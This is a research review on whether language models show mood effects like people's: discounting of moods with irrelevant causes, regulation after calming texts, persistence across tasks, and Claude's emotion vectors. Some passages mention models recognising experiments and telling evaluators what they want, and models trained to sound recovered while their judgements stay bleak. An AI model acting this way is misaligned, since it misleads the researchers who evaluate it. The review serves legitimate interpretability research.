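Steering shows that an added emotion can change a model's judgements, but not whether the model would rely on that emotion less after learning that it had an irrelevant cause. People sometimes discount their moods in this way. Testing whether models do the same is promising because word association gives no reason to expect it, since a sad word is still sad after someone explains why it is there.

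The best-known evidence comes from two experiments by the social psychologists Schwarz and Clore, with 61 and 84 participants, on how people's moods affect their ratings of their own lives. They reported the experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) and described how they had designed them in *Mood as Information* (2003).

### The soundproof room

Around 1980, the leading explanation of mood congruence was selective memory. On this view, a sad person rating their life recalls mostly sad events and bases the rating on those. Schwarz and Clore suspected that people base the rating on the feeling itself. If so, the effect should shrink when people attribute the feeling to something irrelevant, even if they are still thinking about the sad events.

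The experimenters needed a setting that could plausibly make people feel either low or elated, so they used a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told participants that the study was about memory for sound. Some heard that earlier students had felt depressed and tense in the room, some heard that students had felt elated there, and the rest heard nothing about side effects.

Everyone then listened to short piano sequences that they would have to recognise 25 minutes later. To fill the wait, the experimenter asked them to help develop a "Life-Event Inventory" by describing a happy or sad event from their lives in great detail. The experimenter then asked about their life satisfaction, disguising the questions as part of the same inventory.

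The experiment had six groups of about ten people, one for each combination of two moods and three beliefs about the room. Participants who had described a sad event were generally less satisfied with their lives than those who had described a happy one, but this difference disappeared among those who could blame their low mood on the room. The experiment also produced the reverse effect, which psychologists call augmentation, where a bad mood has more influence when people have it despite something that should have cheered them up.

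Every sad participant had just spent a long time recalling a sad event, so the design favoured the memory explanation. Yet that event had little effect on the ratings of participants who blamed the room for their mood.

### The telephone survey

In a more natural version, an interviewer phoned students at the University of Illinois, pretending to call from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Some calls took place on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey period, and others several days into a new spell of rain. The interviewer said nothing about the weather to one group, casually asked a second, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told a third that the study was about how weather affects mood.

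Students' average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days when the interviewer did not mention the weather, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015). Students were about equally satisfied on sunny and rainy days when the interviewer did mention it.

The students also rated their current mood at the end of the call. *Feelings as information* (Schwarz, 1989) reports that drawing attention to the weather did not change these ratings but weakened their correlation with life satisfaction. The students seem to have felt just as low but relied on the feeling less. This distinguishes discounting from regulation, in which the mood itself may change.

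In both experiments, the explanations affected only people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore originally proposed that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so only a bad mood prompts them to look for a cause. That search should distract sad people from other tasks. But when later experimenters gave participants strong or weak arguments to read, sad participants thought about them more carefully than happy ones did. Schwarz and Clore accept that this part of their account needed revision, so the difference between good and bad moods is less well explained than the discounting.

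### Affect as information

These experiments led to the affect-as-information theory, which holds that when something is hard to evaluate, people often simplify the task by asking themselves how they feel about it. They cannot easily separate their reaction to it from the mood they were already in, so they may mistake one for the other. They treat whatever they feel as relevant unless something makes them doubt that it is.

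On this theory, emotions affect unrelated judgements less than moods do because people know what their emotions are about, as when they are angry *about* something. Schwarz describes an experiment by Dacher Keltner and a colleague in which some sad participants had to name the emotions they were feeling. Their mood then had much less effect on their life satisfaction, perhaps because naming an emotion leads people to think of its cause. Asking a model to report its mood just before the test question may therefore introduce a step that weakens the effect in people.

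Fear can show both discounting and augmentation. In another study that Schwarz describes, heavy smokers took a placebo pill and then watched a frightening film about the harms of smoking. Those who believed the pill caused arousal could blame it for their reaction and formed a weaker intention to cut down, while those who believed it was a tranquilliser formed a stronger one. The difference persisted in their daily reports of how much they smoked over the next two weeks.

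However, Schwarz and Clore note that people also discount ideas, not just feelings, when they realise that an earlier task brought those ideas to mind. Someone who has just memorised the word "reckless" may judge a stranger to be reckless, but is less likely to do so after noticing the connection. So a model that discounted a sad passage might only be treating it as irrelevant text.

### The replication record

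The 1983 experiments were small. If the telephone survey's 84 respondents were evenly divided, each of its six groups had 14 people. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the 95% confidence interval for the 1.71-point gap runs from about 0.4 to 3.0. Discounting is harder to establish because it is a difference between two such gaps. With 14 people in each of four groups, that difference has a standard error of about 0.9, so even if a 1.71-point gap disappeared completely, the difference would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero.

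In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) argues that the effect of weather does not replicate. He describes it as "basically zero" in the 90,000 Australian survey responses that Feddersen and colleagues analysed. A study of a million Americans also found no effect, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. He points out that the gap in the original study is larger than the 1.5-point gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

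Other large studies have found an effect, but a small one. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* (Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, 2017) reports an effect that is statistically significant but small compared with the major social and economic influences on well-being. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a very large Chinese dataset in which people were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days. These results are compatible with the slightly harsher hotel reviews that guests wrote on rainy days. The effects are small partly because weather has little influence on people's moods, as *The mysterious inefficacy of weather* (Yarkoni, 2015) explains in a review of the research.

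Schwarz objected that the 1983 survey was about misattributing a mood, and that the supposed replications did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the failed replications do not refute the theory. But they weaken the survey as evidence for it, because if rain barely changes how people rate their lives, there is almost no effect to discount.

Laboratory studies avoid this problem by inducing moods directly, and their results are also weaker than those of 1983. Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, ran nine tests and found much smaller and less consistent effects on life satisfaction. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports experiments that changed most participants' moods but had little or no effect on their answers about work, health and personality. People may already have settled opinions on these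 subjects, which would reduce the influence of mood on their answers.

Discounting in people is therefore plausible but not firmly established, at least for ratings of one's own life. If the true effect of mood were a tenth of the 1983 gap, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting complete discounting. They can easily collect that many answers from a model, but they would also need many different scenarios, because repeated answers to the same prompt mostly measure the model's randomness.

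The weak human evidence also makes discounting a less informative test for models. In the earlier calculation, a model with a functional mood was assumed to show discounting with probability 0.8. If people discount unreliably, 0.5 is a more reasonable figure. A positive result would then raise confidence in a functional mood from 5% to about 8%, instead of 12%.

### What the training text predicts

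Discounting can also come from text alone, because people write things like "I was in a foul mood, but it was only the rain" and then soften what they said about a friend. In the toy corpus, 1,400 of the 2,000 sad narrators took a friend's silence as a snub. Suppose 200 of the sad narrators blame their mood on something trivial, and only 90 of these see a snub. The rates are then

*P*(snub | sad, trivial cause) = 90 / 200 = 45%

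*P*(snub | sad, no trivial cause) = 1,310 / 1,800 ≈ 73%.

Narrators who are not sad see a snub 30% of the time. A model that had learned these rates would show a mood effect of 43 percentage points without the explanation and 15 points with it. It could show this substantial discounting without having a mood. Narrators who blame the rain may be less sad than grieving narrators, or more inclined to question their own reactions. The model could learn the lower rate in either case.

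The prediction depends on the wording, however. "It was only the rain" implies that the mood shouldn't be taken too seriously. "It has been raining all week" doesn't imply this, and might even lead a model to a bleaker interpretation, because novelists often use rain to make a scene gloomier. In the telephone survey, a casual question about the weather was enough to produce discounting. If ordinary writing seldom shows sad people becoming more charitable after a passing mention of rain, the corpus explanation predicts discounting when the text explicitly blames the mood on the rain, but little or none when it mentions the rain only casually.

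The folk theory of emotion probably doesn't include the effect of casually mentioning the weather either. After the survey, Schwarz and Clore's interviewers all remarked that people are obviously happier on sunny days, but none had realised that mentioning the weather made a difference. A novelist who shared their view would have no reason to write the effect into a story. Psychologists have written about it at length, though, and the 1983 paper is among the 20 most cited in its journal. An experimenter should therefore avoid rain, life satisfaction and anything else that would help a model recognise the study.

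Tak and colleagues, who include Schwarz, note that a prompt describing an emotion makes its source explicit, whereas human emotions have stronger effects when their source is not salient. They leave less obvious ways of inducing emotion for future work. Prompted fear affected gambling more than steered fear did. If models treated emotion as people do, prompted fear should have had a fairly weak effect, since its source was explicit. But the comparison is not a fair test of discounting, because a model that discounted the fear would have been disobeying its instructions.

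### A two-by-two design

A basic test needs four groups of prompts, with a sad or neutral passage and with or without a statement about the source of any mood. The model then rates something unrelated, such as how hostile an ambiguous email from a colleague is, from 1 to 10. The means in this table are invented:

| | Neutral passage | Sad passage | Effect of the sad passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source statement | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
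| Source statement | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

The measure of discounting is the difference between the two effects:

*D* = (6.8 − 5.0) − (5.6 − 4.9) = 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Here the statement removed about 60% of the effect. The neutral passages are needed because the statement might lower the model's ratings whatever it had read. If the rating after a neutral passage had also fallen by 1.2 points, to 3.8, *D* would be zero, but a researcher who looked only at the sad passages would still see the rating fall from 6.8 to 5.6.

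The statement should make sense after either kind of passage, as the story about the room did for both happy and sad participants. One possibility is "Readers often report feeling low after passages in this series." The statement should not ask the model to correct for anything, since that would test whether the model follows instructions. Some prompts should instead contain an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how long the passages take to read, because any extra sentence might dilute the effect of the sad passage.

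Existing experiments on models come close to this design but lack the necessary comparison. Saim and Jiang could have given a trivial reason for each emotion, as in "Feeling sad because of the rain", although the sadness would still have belonged to the person being judged. Zheng told every model that the images had nothing to do with the investment, so we can't tell whether that statement reduced the images' effect. Being told that a picture is irrelevant to a stock is also different from being told that the picture caused one's mood.

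Even a large *D* in this basic design would be weak evidence of a functional mood. The sad passage and the statement are both in the prompt, so the model could combine them as it would combine any two facts about a narrator.

### Removing the mood from the prompt

In a harder version, the experimenter would induce the mood by steering and leave all mood-related content out of the passage. Half of the runs would have a sadness direction added to the activations and half would not, but the prompts would be identical. Each prompt would then offer one of three causes:

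- **A true cause:** the experimenter has changed the model's internal activations in a way that can make its answers gloomier.
- **A false but plausible cause:** the unusual layout of the prompt tends to make models' answers gloomier.
- **An irrelevant cause:** the prompt is a translation, which may explain any odd spellings.

Another set of prompts would give no cause for the mood. The false cause corresponds to the room in Schwarz and Clore's experiment, which was not the real source of participants' sadness. If a model uses its mood as information, a false cause should shrink the effect as much as a true one, as long as the model finds it believable.

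| Account | After a true or false cause | After an irrelevant cause |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | The steering effect stays the same, or grows because of the word "gloomier" | The effect stays the same |
| Compliance | Ratings change equally with and without steering, so *D* is near zero | The effect stays the same |
| Narrator inference | The effect shrinks if sad narrators in the training text soften their judgements when given an excuse | The effect stays the same |
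| Functional mood used as information | The effect shrinks | The effect stays the same |

The main advantage over the basic design is in the compliance row. A model that merely treats the statement as a request for less gloomy answers should adjust its ratings by the same amount with and without steering, because the prompt doesn't indicate whether it is being steered. If the adjustment is larger under steering, it must depend in some way on the model's internal state.

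This argument holds only if the model answers with a single number. If it writes out its reasoning first, steering may fill that text with gloomy remarks, which the model could then detect and correct for, as it might in anyone's writing. The experiment would also need a control that steers with random directions of the same size.

The experimenter should also measure the model's activations along the sadness direction at later layers. In the telephone survey, mentioning the weather left people's moods unchanged but weakened the link between mood and judgement. The equivalent result in a model would be that activation along the sadness direction stayed the same while its effect on the ratings shrank. If the statement lowered the activation, the model would have become less sad by this measure, which is closer to regulation than to discounting.

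Narrator inference is the hardest account to rule out, because steering may simply make a sad narrator more likely. It would help to introduce the false cause casually, such as by asking about the layout in passing without mentioning gloom, because ordinary writing gives little reason to expect such a question to make anyone more charitable. But the question would also give a model little reason to connect the layout with its mood, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.

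A functional mood does not have to produce discounting, either, because it might affect judgement through memory or attention without the model treating it as information. This is roughly how moods work in people according to the memory explanation. The case for a functional mood would be strongest if both the true and the false cause reduced the effect, the irrelevant cause did not, and the pattern held for the model's own decisions as well as its ratings.

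Even that result would not show that the model felt anything. Schwarz and Clore could assume that their sad participants felt sad, and they tested what people did with the feeling. Researchers cannot assume this of a model, and discounting does not establish it. A car's software may ignore the outside temperature sensor just after the engine stops, because engine heat has warmed the sensor. The software is discounting a reading with an irrelevant cause, and nobody supposes that the car feels warm. A failure to discount would be equally weak evidence against feeling, since Schwarz and Clore's happy participants did not discount their moods.

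## Regulation: relaxation texts and unprompted recovery

Besides discounting a mood, people can regulate it, for example by going for a walk or thinking about something pleasant. Two research groups report inducing moods in language models and then reducing them with relaxation exercises. In both studies, however, the researchers supplied the exercise, and a calming text may change a model's answers for the same reason a frightening one does.

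### Trauma followed by mindfulness

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about current anxiety. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. In people, scores up to 37 indicate little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when the prompt contained only the questionnaire.

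The researchers then put a first-person account of about 300 words, describing a traumatic experience, before each item. In another condition, they added a mindfulness exercise of similar length after the account. They used five accounts and five exercises, and the last column of the table averages over the exercises.

| Traumatic account | Score after the account | Score after the account and an exercise |
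|---|---|---|
| Road accident | 61.6 | 37.0 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 39.0 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.8 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 40.6 |
| Military trauma | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| **Average** | **67.8** | **44.4** |

The trauma accounts raised the average score by 37 points, and the exercises then lowered it by 23.4, about 63% of the increase. When the researchers used a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual instead of an exercise, the passage barely changed the score. The exercises therefore did more than add text between the trauma account and the question.

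But GPT-4 had no opportunity to calm down gradually. Ben-Zion and colleagues put each item in a separate prompt with its own copy of the account and the exercise, so nothing carried over from one item to the next. They call "state anxiety" a metaphor and leave it to future work to test whether models can regulate their own states. They had hoped that relaxation would make a model's answers less biased, but they measured only the questionnaire scores, which reflect what GPT-4 reported about itself and not how it judged anything else.

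The most effective exercise, which GPT-4 had written specifically for chatbots, lowered the average to 35.6, whereas an exercise about a winter landscape lowered it only to 54. This may be because a text written for a chatbot makes the model more likely to answer the questionnaire as a chatbot rather than as the traumatised narrator, and chatbots usually answer that they are not tense.

### Sadness and sentence completion

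In *Large language models as models of human psychopathology* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues in Dresden also measured an effect of mood on something other than self-report. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. After a sadness prompt, models tended to complete sentences more negatively.

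The researchers then gave the models the same mindfulness instructions that psychologists give to people, including one to sit calmly. In the Nautilus interview *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg reports that the sadness declined and the negative completions went away.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea, an outside expert, points out that only some states recovered to baseline, while sadness, anger and disgust remained above it. He considers the design rigorous for a proof of concept, partly because a neutral control had a much smaller calming effect than the mindfulness exercise. But the researchers ran each condition only five times and measured the negativity bias in only one model.

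Five runs of the same prompt do not show whether the result would hold if the prompt were worded differently. The other expert, AI researcher Alba María Mármol Romero, warns that small changes in wording or in the order of options can produce completely different responses. Aceituno Cea also notes that the researchers used GPT-4 to draft the prompts they later used to test the models.

If sadness stayed above baseline while its effect on sentence completion disappeared, the result would look like regulation of a mood's effects without full recovery from the mood. But the researchers rated sadness in six models and measured the completions in one, so the two findings may not apply to the same model. With so few runs, a small remaining bias would also be easy to miss.

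Wekenborg says that audiences regularly ask whether the models simply recognise the experiment and try to please the researchers. Wekenborg accepts that this may be so, but replies that the output changes either way. That is a good reason for a hospital to care about the effect, but it doesn't help establish the cause. Mármol Romero raises the same concern and adds that the study acknowledges models' tendency to give evaluators the answer they want. A mindfulness script makes that answer especially obvious, because a model's training text will have included many reports that mindfulness reduces distress.

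Wekenborg found that larger models responded more strongly to the mood prompts. Saim and Jiang and Zheng found roughly the opposite, with more capable models less affected by emotional material. The difference would make sense if Wekenborg's prompts worked partly as instructions to play a character, since more capable models tend to follow instructions better.

### Why a calming text should work on a text predictor

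The corpus explanation predicts most of these results. In the toy corpus, a sentence about not sleeping made a sad narrator 80% likely, and the expected rate of perceived snubs rose from 38% to 62%. Suppose the narrator then describes breathing slowly and feeling calmer, and that narrators who are not sad write such sentences four times as often as sad ones. The odds of a sad narrator fall from 4 to 1 to even, and the expected rate of snubs becomes

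30% + 40% × 0.5 = 50%.

The calming sentences have removed half of the increase. A page from a vacuum cleaner manual is about equally likely whatever mood the narrator is in, so it would leave the rate at about 62%. To bring the rate back to 38%, the calming sentences would have to be 16 times as common among narrators who are not sad. Incomplete recovery is therefore unsurprising, and the effect of a more harrowing account should take more calming text to reverse, as it did with the military account.

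Other text-based mechanisms predict the same result. Stories about people who meditate usually end with them feeling better, so a model that had learned typical continuations would report less anxiety after a relaxation exercise. Even word association would produce some recovery, because "warm" and "gentle" would offset "blood" and "screaming". Recovery after a calming text is therefore a weaker test than discounting.

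A functional mood could also respond to a calming text, as people's moods do, so recovery of this kind hardly favours either explanation.

Recovery may depend on the conversation even in a system designed with a mood variable. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents with an added valence variable, which followed fixed update rules during a 25-turn dialogue. Under two versions of the rules, valence became positive again in all five runs at around turn 14, when the dialogue turned to reconciliation. Under a version that made valence change much more slowly, it never recovered, and neither did agents without the variable. A mood-like state can therefore exist without recovering by itself, so a failure to recover is only weak evidence that a model has no functional mood.

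### How people repair a mood

People often recover from a low mood without a relaxation exercise, and one way is by recalling happier times. Parrott and Sabini (1990), in *Mood and Memory Under Natural Conditions*, found in two field studies that people in naturally occurring happy moods recalled more negative memories from their own lives than people in bad moods did. Three laboratory experiments suggested that this reversal of mood-congruent recall is reliable when people are unaware that their mood is relevant to the experiment. They propose that the reversal is related to mood regulation.

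*Mood-Congruent Memory and Natural Mood* found the usual mood-congruent pattern in everyday moods, so the reversal is not universal. Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Mood Incongruent Recall* (Medianu, 2007) reviews three experiments by Forgas and Ciarrochi in which sad participants first produced mood-congruent material and then increasingly incongruent material. Forgas and Ciarrochi interpret this as an active reversal, because a fading mood would only return people to neutral.

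Mood repair also seems to depend on motive. In a study by Erber and Erber that Medianu describes, sad students about to attend a demanding class tended to recall positive events. In another, by Josephson, Singer and Salovey, both depressed and non-depressed participants first recalled a sad memory after a sad mood induction. Non-depressed participants then tended to recall a happier memory, while depressed participants tended to recall another sad one. Of those who switched to a happier memory, 68% said they were trying to lift their mood.

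Recalling something happy does not always improve mood. *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder* describes studies in which clinically depressed people could recall positive memories as well as others could, but were less able to use them to feel better. Negative memories can also improve mood. Nourkova and Gofman (2022), in *Deliberately Retrieved Negative Memories Can Improve Mood*, tested 99 students and suggest that remembering a bad time can help by making the present look better in comparison. An experimenter therefore cannot identify regulation just by counting the happy memories a person or a model produces.

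Training text includes some examples of mood regulation, because people who deliberately cheer themselves up often describe doing so. A model could learn from them to continue a sad monologue with "but then I thought of last summer". Training text explains less well the kind of repair that Parrott and Sabini found, because people who are unaware that their mood matters are less likely to write about correcting it, and because folk theory suggests that sad people dwell on sad memories.

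A closer test would give models a fixed list of happy and sad events and a task that hides the researcher's interest in mood. The researcher would check whether a sad induction made the models choose sad events at first and happy ones later. They would have to make the prediction from human text before running the test.

Therapy transcripts are one source for such a prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, compiled 76 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy from public videos and compared them with sessions written by language models. They tracked the emotional ratings of words over a moving ten-word window and calculated how quickly each speaker returned to their usual level after a shift. The same calculation on diaries could give a recovery rate for ordinary writing. But ratings over ten words can return to normal just because the speaker has changed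 the subject, and clients in therapy have a counsellor encouraging them to recover.

### Recovery that no text prompts

Recovery from a steered mood would be harder to predict from the corpus explanation if neither the prompt nor the model's own words had mentioned the mood. The nearest evidence concerns irrelevant topics. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

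With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

This apparently unprompted self-correction could have been a reaction to the strange text the model had just written. To check, McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into an unsteered version of the model. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison, so the text alone can trigger a restart.

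The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how relevant the model's text was while the steering continued. The score was 8.7 with no relevant text to build on, 30.4 when the model continued from an ordinary relevant passage, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. Recent relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

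A sad model might have less reason to restart its answer, because a slightly bleak interpretation of an email is not an obvious mistake in the way that writing about body positions in answer to a question about probability is. A test for moods should therefore check for a gradual change in judgement instead of an announced correction.

An experimenter could steer a model towards sadness while it answers twenty unrelated questions, each with a single number. Neither the prompts nor the questions would mention feelings. After each answer, the experimenter would replace the model's number in the record with the one an unsteered copy gave, so that the model could not detect sadness in its earlier answers. Narrator inference predicts a roughly constant effect, because the steering keeps making a sad narrator likely and nothing in the text suggests that the narrator's mood has improved. If the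 effect shrank over the series anyway, something inside the model would probably have counteracted the steering.

The experiment would need several comparisons:

- **Random directions** would show whether the model resists any disturbance, as Llama resisted irrelevant topics.
- **A happiness direction** would show whether the resistance depends on valence. People usually have more reason to repair a bad mood than a good one.
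- **Notice of a demanding task** in half of the runs would test for a motive, as the upcoming class did in the study by Erber and Erber.
- **Different question orders** would prevent a few insensitive questions at the end from looking like recovery.

The most striking result would be a reversal, in which the steered model's later answers became more positive than the unsteered copy's. But a reversal might only be an automatic adjustment to a sustained disturbance, as when a thermostat overshoots its target. The comparison with human mood repair would be more convincing if the adjustment also depended on the upcoming task.

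Suppose a shrinking effect has a probability of 0.3 if the model has a functional mood and 0.05 if it does not. Finding one would raise confidence in a functional mood from 5% to about 24%, while failing to find one would lower it only to about 4%. The assumed 0.05 would be too low if developers had trained the model to return to a calm or cheerful state.

### Post-training as another source of recovery

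Many people prefer an assistant that stays calm and constructive. A model trained on their preferences may return to an even tone after a sad passage, even if sad narrators in its pretraining text stay sad. Post-training, more than pairings in human writing, would then explain the apparent regulation without assuming that the model has a mood. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces anxious-sounding answers.

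Bardol (2025) reports a possible example in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*. Bardol wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions and gave them to GPT-4. The neutral version of one was "Does coffee improve concentration?", while the negative version called the claim "dubious" and invited GPT-4 to agree. GPT-4 then classified its own answers as positive, neutral or negative.

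| Wording of the question | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

Negative wording produced more than twice as many positive answers as neutral wording, and no more negative ones. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that training with human feedback rewards comforting replies to users who seem distressed.

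The rebound finding is weaker than its name implies. Bardol reports in the abstract that about 14% of the answers to negative questions were negative, but that figure is the share for all 156 prompts, and it does not match the table either. The negative questions expressed scepticism rather than sadness, and GPT-4 classified whether its answer took an affirmative position on the question, not the answer's emotional tone. If a user calls a claim dubious and asks "Don't you think so?", an affirmative answer could mean that GPT-4 shares the user's doubts. Some of the apparent rebound may therefore be agreement with the user. Bardol collected only one answer per prompt and tested no base model, so the role of human feedback remains a hypothesis.

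Training can produce the outward signs of self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on invented responses that go off topic, admit the error and then answer properly. The model restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Similarly, a model trained on reassuring answers might learn to sound as if it had recovered while its judgements stayed as bleak as before.

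Researchers could investigate this by running the twenty-question experiment on a base model and on the assistant trained from it. If only the assistant recovered, post-training would be the likely source. They could then compare the assistant's tone with its judgements. If it wrote cheerfully but still interpreted a colleague's ambiguous email as hostile, it would have learned only to sound cheerful.

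If the judgements also recovered and activation along the sadness direction fell at later layers, post-training might have given the model a way to regulate an internal state. That state could still be a functional mood.

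## Persistence across tasks and the emotion vectors found in Claude

People's moods outlast the events that caused them. Someone who gets bad news at breakfast may still judge a colleague harshly at lunch while thinking about something else. If a sad passage made a model's answers gloomier in later, unrelated tasks, this would not necessarily show a lasting mood, because in most experiments all the tasks take place in one conversation and the passage is still in the model's input.

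Most language models are transformers, which draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the layers of the network compute keys and values, which are lists of numbers. To process a new token, a layer computes a query *q*, compares it with the key *k* of each token so far, and takes a weighted average of the values. The weight on token *i* is

*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

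where *d* is the length of a key. A token gets a large weight if its key matches the query well, even if it appeared thousands of tokens earlier. A model answering its tenth question can therefore use the sad passage almost as directly as when it answered the first.

Narrators also tend to stay sad for pages. *SCoPE* (2026) summarises research on emotional inertia, which finds that people's past emotional states predict their later ones, although emotions fade towards a baseline. Diaries and novels probably record both tendencies. Suppose that in the toy corpus, a sad narrator has a 10% chance of cheering up from one page to the next, and any other narrator has a 2.5% chance of becoming sad. This keeps the overall share of sad narrators at 20%. If the first page makes a sad narrator 80% likely, the probability *n* pages later is

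20% + 60% × 0.875ⁿ.

The expected rate of perceived snubs is then 62% at first, 50% after five pages and 44% after ten, compared with 38% if the first page had given no sign of the narrator's mood. A text predictor with no mood should therefore show an effect that lasts for a while and gradually fades, as a mood does.

### What researchers have measured within one conversation

Wekenborg told Nautilus that in the Dresden study the model stayed in the induced negative mood "across a number of cognitive tests". The team is now investigating how much text a conversation can contain before the effect fades, but has no results yet. The answer would be hard to interpret without a comparable figure for how long human narrators stay sad.

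*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) measured how long a trace of emotion remains in a model's activations. The researchers gave two small models emotional messages and trained a classifier to identify the user's emotion from the activations during the reply. They tested it up to 400 tokens into the reply. The trace faded over that span, and anger and fear lasted longest. However, the user's message was still available to the model throughout. The researchers also note that assistants tend to keep up a calming or sympathetic tone with upset users, so the classifier may have detected that tone.

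A lasting trace does not necessarily affect what a model does. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks and has to learn which decks are worth choosing. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. Before the game, the model wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the model's context throughout the game.

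On average, the emotional scenes made no significant difference to the models' choices. In the human study that Ho and colleagues followed, happy people's results improved sharply early in the game, while sad people's improved more gradually. Anger had some effects, but they varied between models. With one simple agent design, an angry scene made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later.

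With 18 games per condition, the study was likely to detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller effects. The game also gives clear feedback after every draw, which leaves less room for mood to affect judgement than an ambiguous email does. Still, the result shows that an emotional passage can remain in the input for a whole task without much effect on the model's behaviour.

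Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, tested a longer exposure to emotional material. They gave models from eight families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, 15 sad news articles in a row and had them answer a set of psychological questionnaires after every three. Depression scores generally rose over about the first eight rounds, then levelled off, and later fell in several models. Xu and colleagues call this decline "defensive numbing" and compare it with human reactions to chronic stress. Scores for aggression, fear and jealousy barely changed.

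This is weak evidence of persistence because the models kept receiving sad articles until the end. The researchers also supplied some of the continuity. They report that the long series of articles caused "catastrophic forgetting", so they extracted each model's emotional state from its self-reports and questionnaire scores and reconstructed it as the experiment went on. Giving a model a record of how depressed it was could easily lead it to produce similar answers again. The late decline is harder to explain, but answering the same questionnaires for the fourth or fifth time could also have changed the models' answers.

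Xu and colleagues then tested the models on other tasks. After the 15 articles, performance in translation, summarising and factual questions typically changed by no more than 1%. Story continuations changed more, and the GPT-4o judge often rated them higher than before. The corpus explanation predicts this kind of difference, because a narrator's mood matters much more to a story than to a translation.

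### How Anthropic found the emotion vectors

These studies mostly measured what models wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose study Anthropic published in April 2026, looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write short stories for 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion in other ways, through behaviour or dialogue, for example. To check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion, the researchers read ten for each of 30 emotions.

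They then ran the stories through Claude and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *h̄*ₑ is the average for stories about emotion *e*, and *h̄* is the average across all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is

*v*ₑ = *h̄*ₑ − *h̄*.

Subtracting *h̄* removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The vectors still picked up some influences unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also ran unemotional dialogues through Claude. They found the main directions in which its activations varied, taking enough of them to cover half of the variance. If *u*₁, …, *u*ₘ are these directions, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

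*v*ₑ − Σᵢ (*v*ₑ·*u*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ.

An emotion is more active at a token when Claude's activation there points more closely along that emotion's cleaned vector. Most measurements came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The researchers first checked the vectors on messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a user wrote that their dog had died that morning after fourteen years and that they did not know what to do with its things. The "sad" vector was strongly active just before Claude's reply. In another, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose approached a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Because only the dose changed, a running count of negative words cannot explain this result.

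To see whether the vectors affected Claude's choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. Claude chose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, best known as chess ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (*r* = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (*r* = −0.74).

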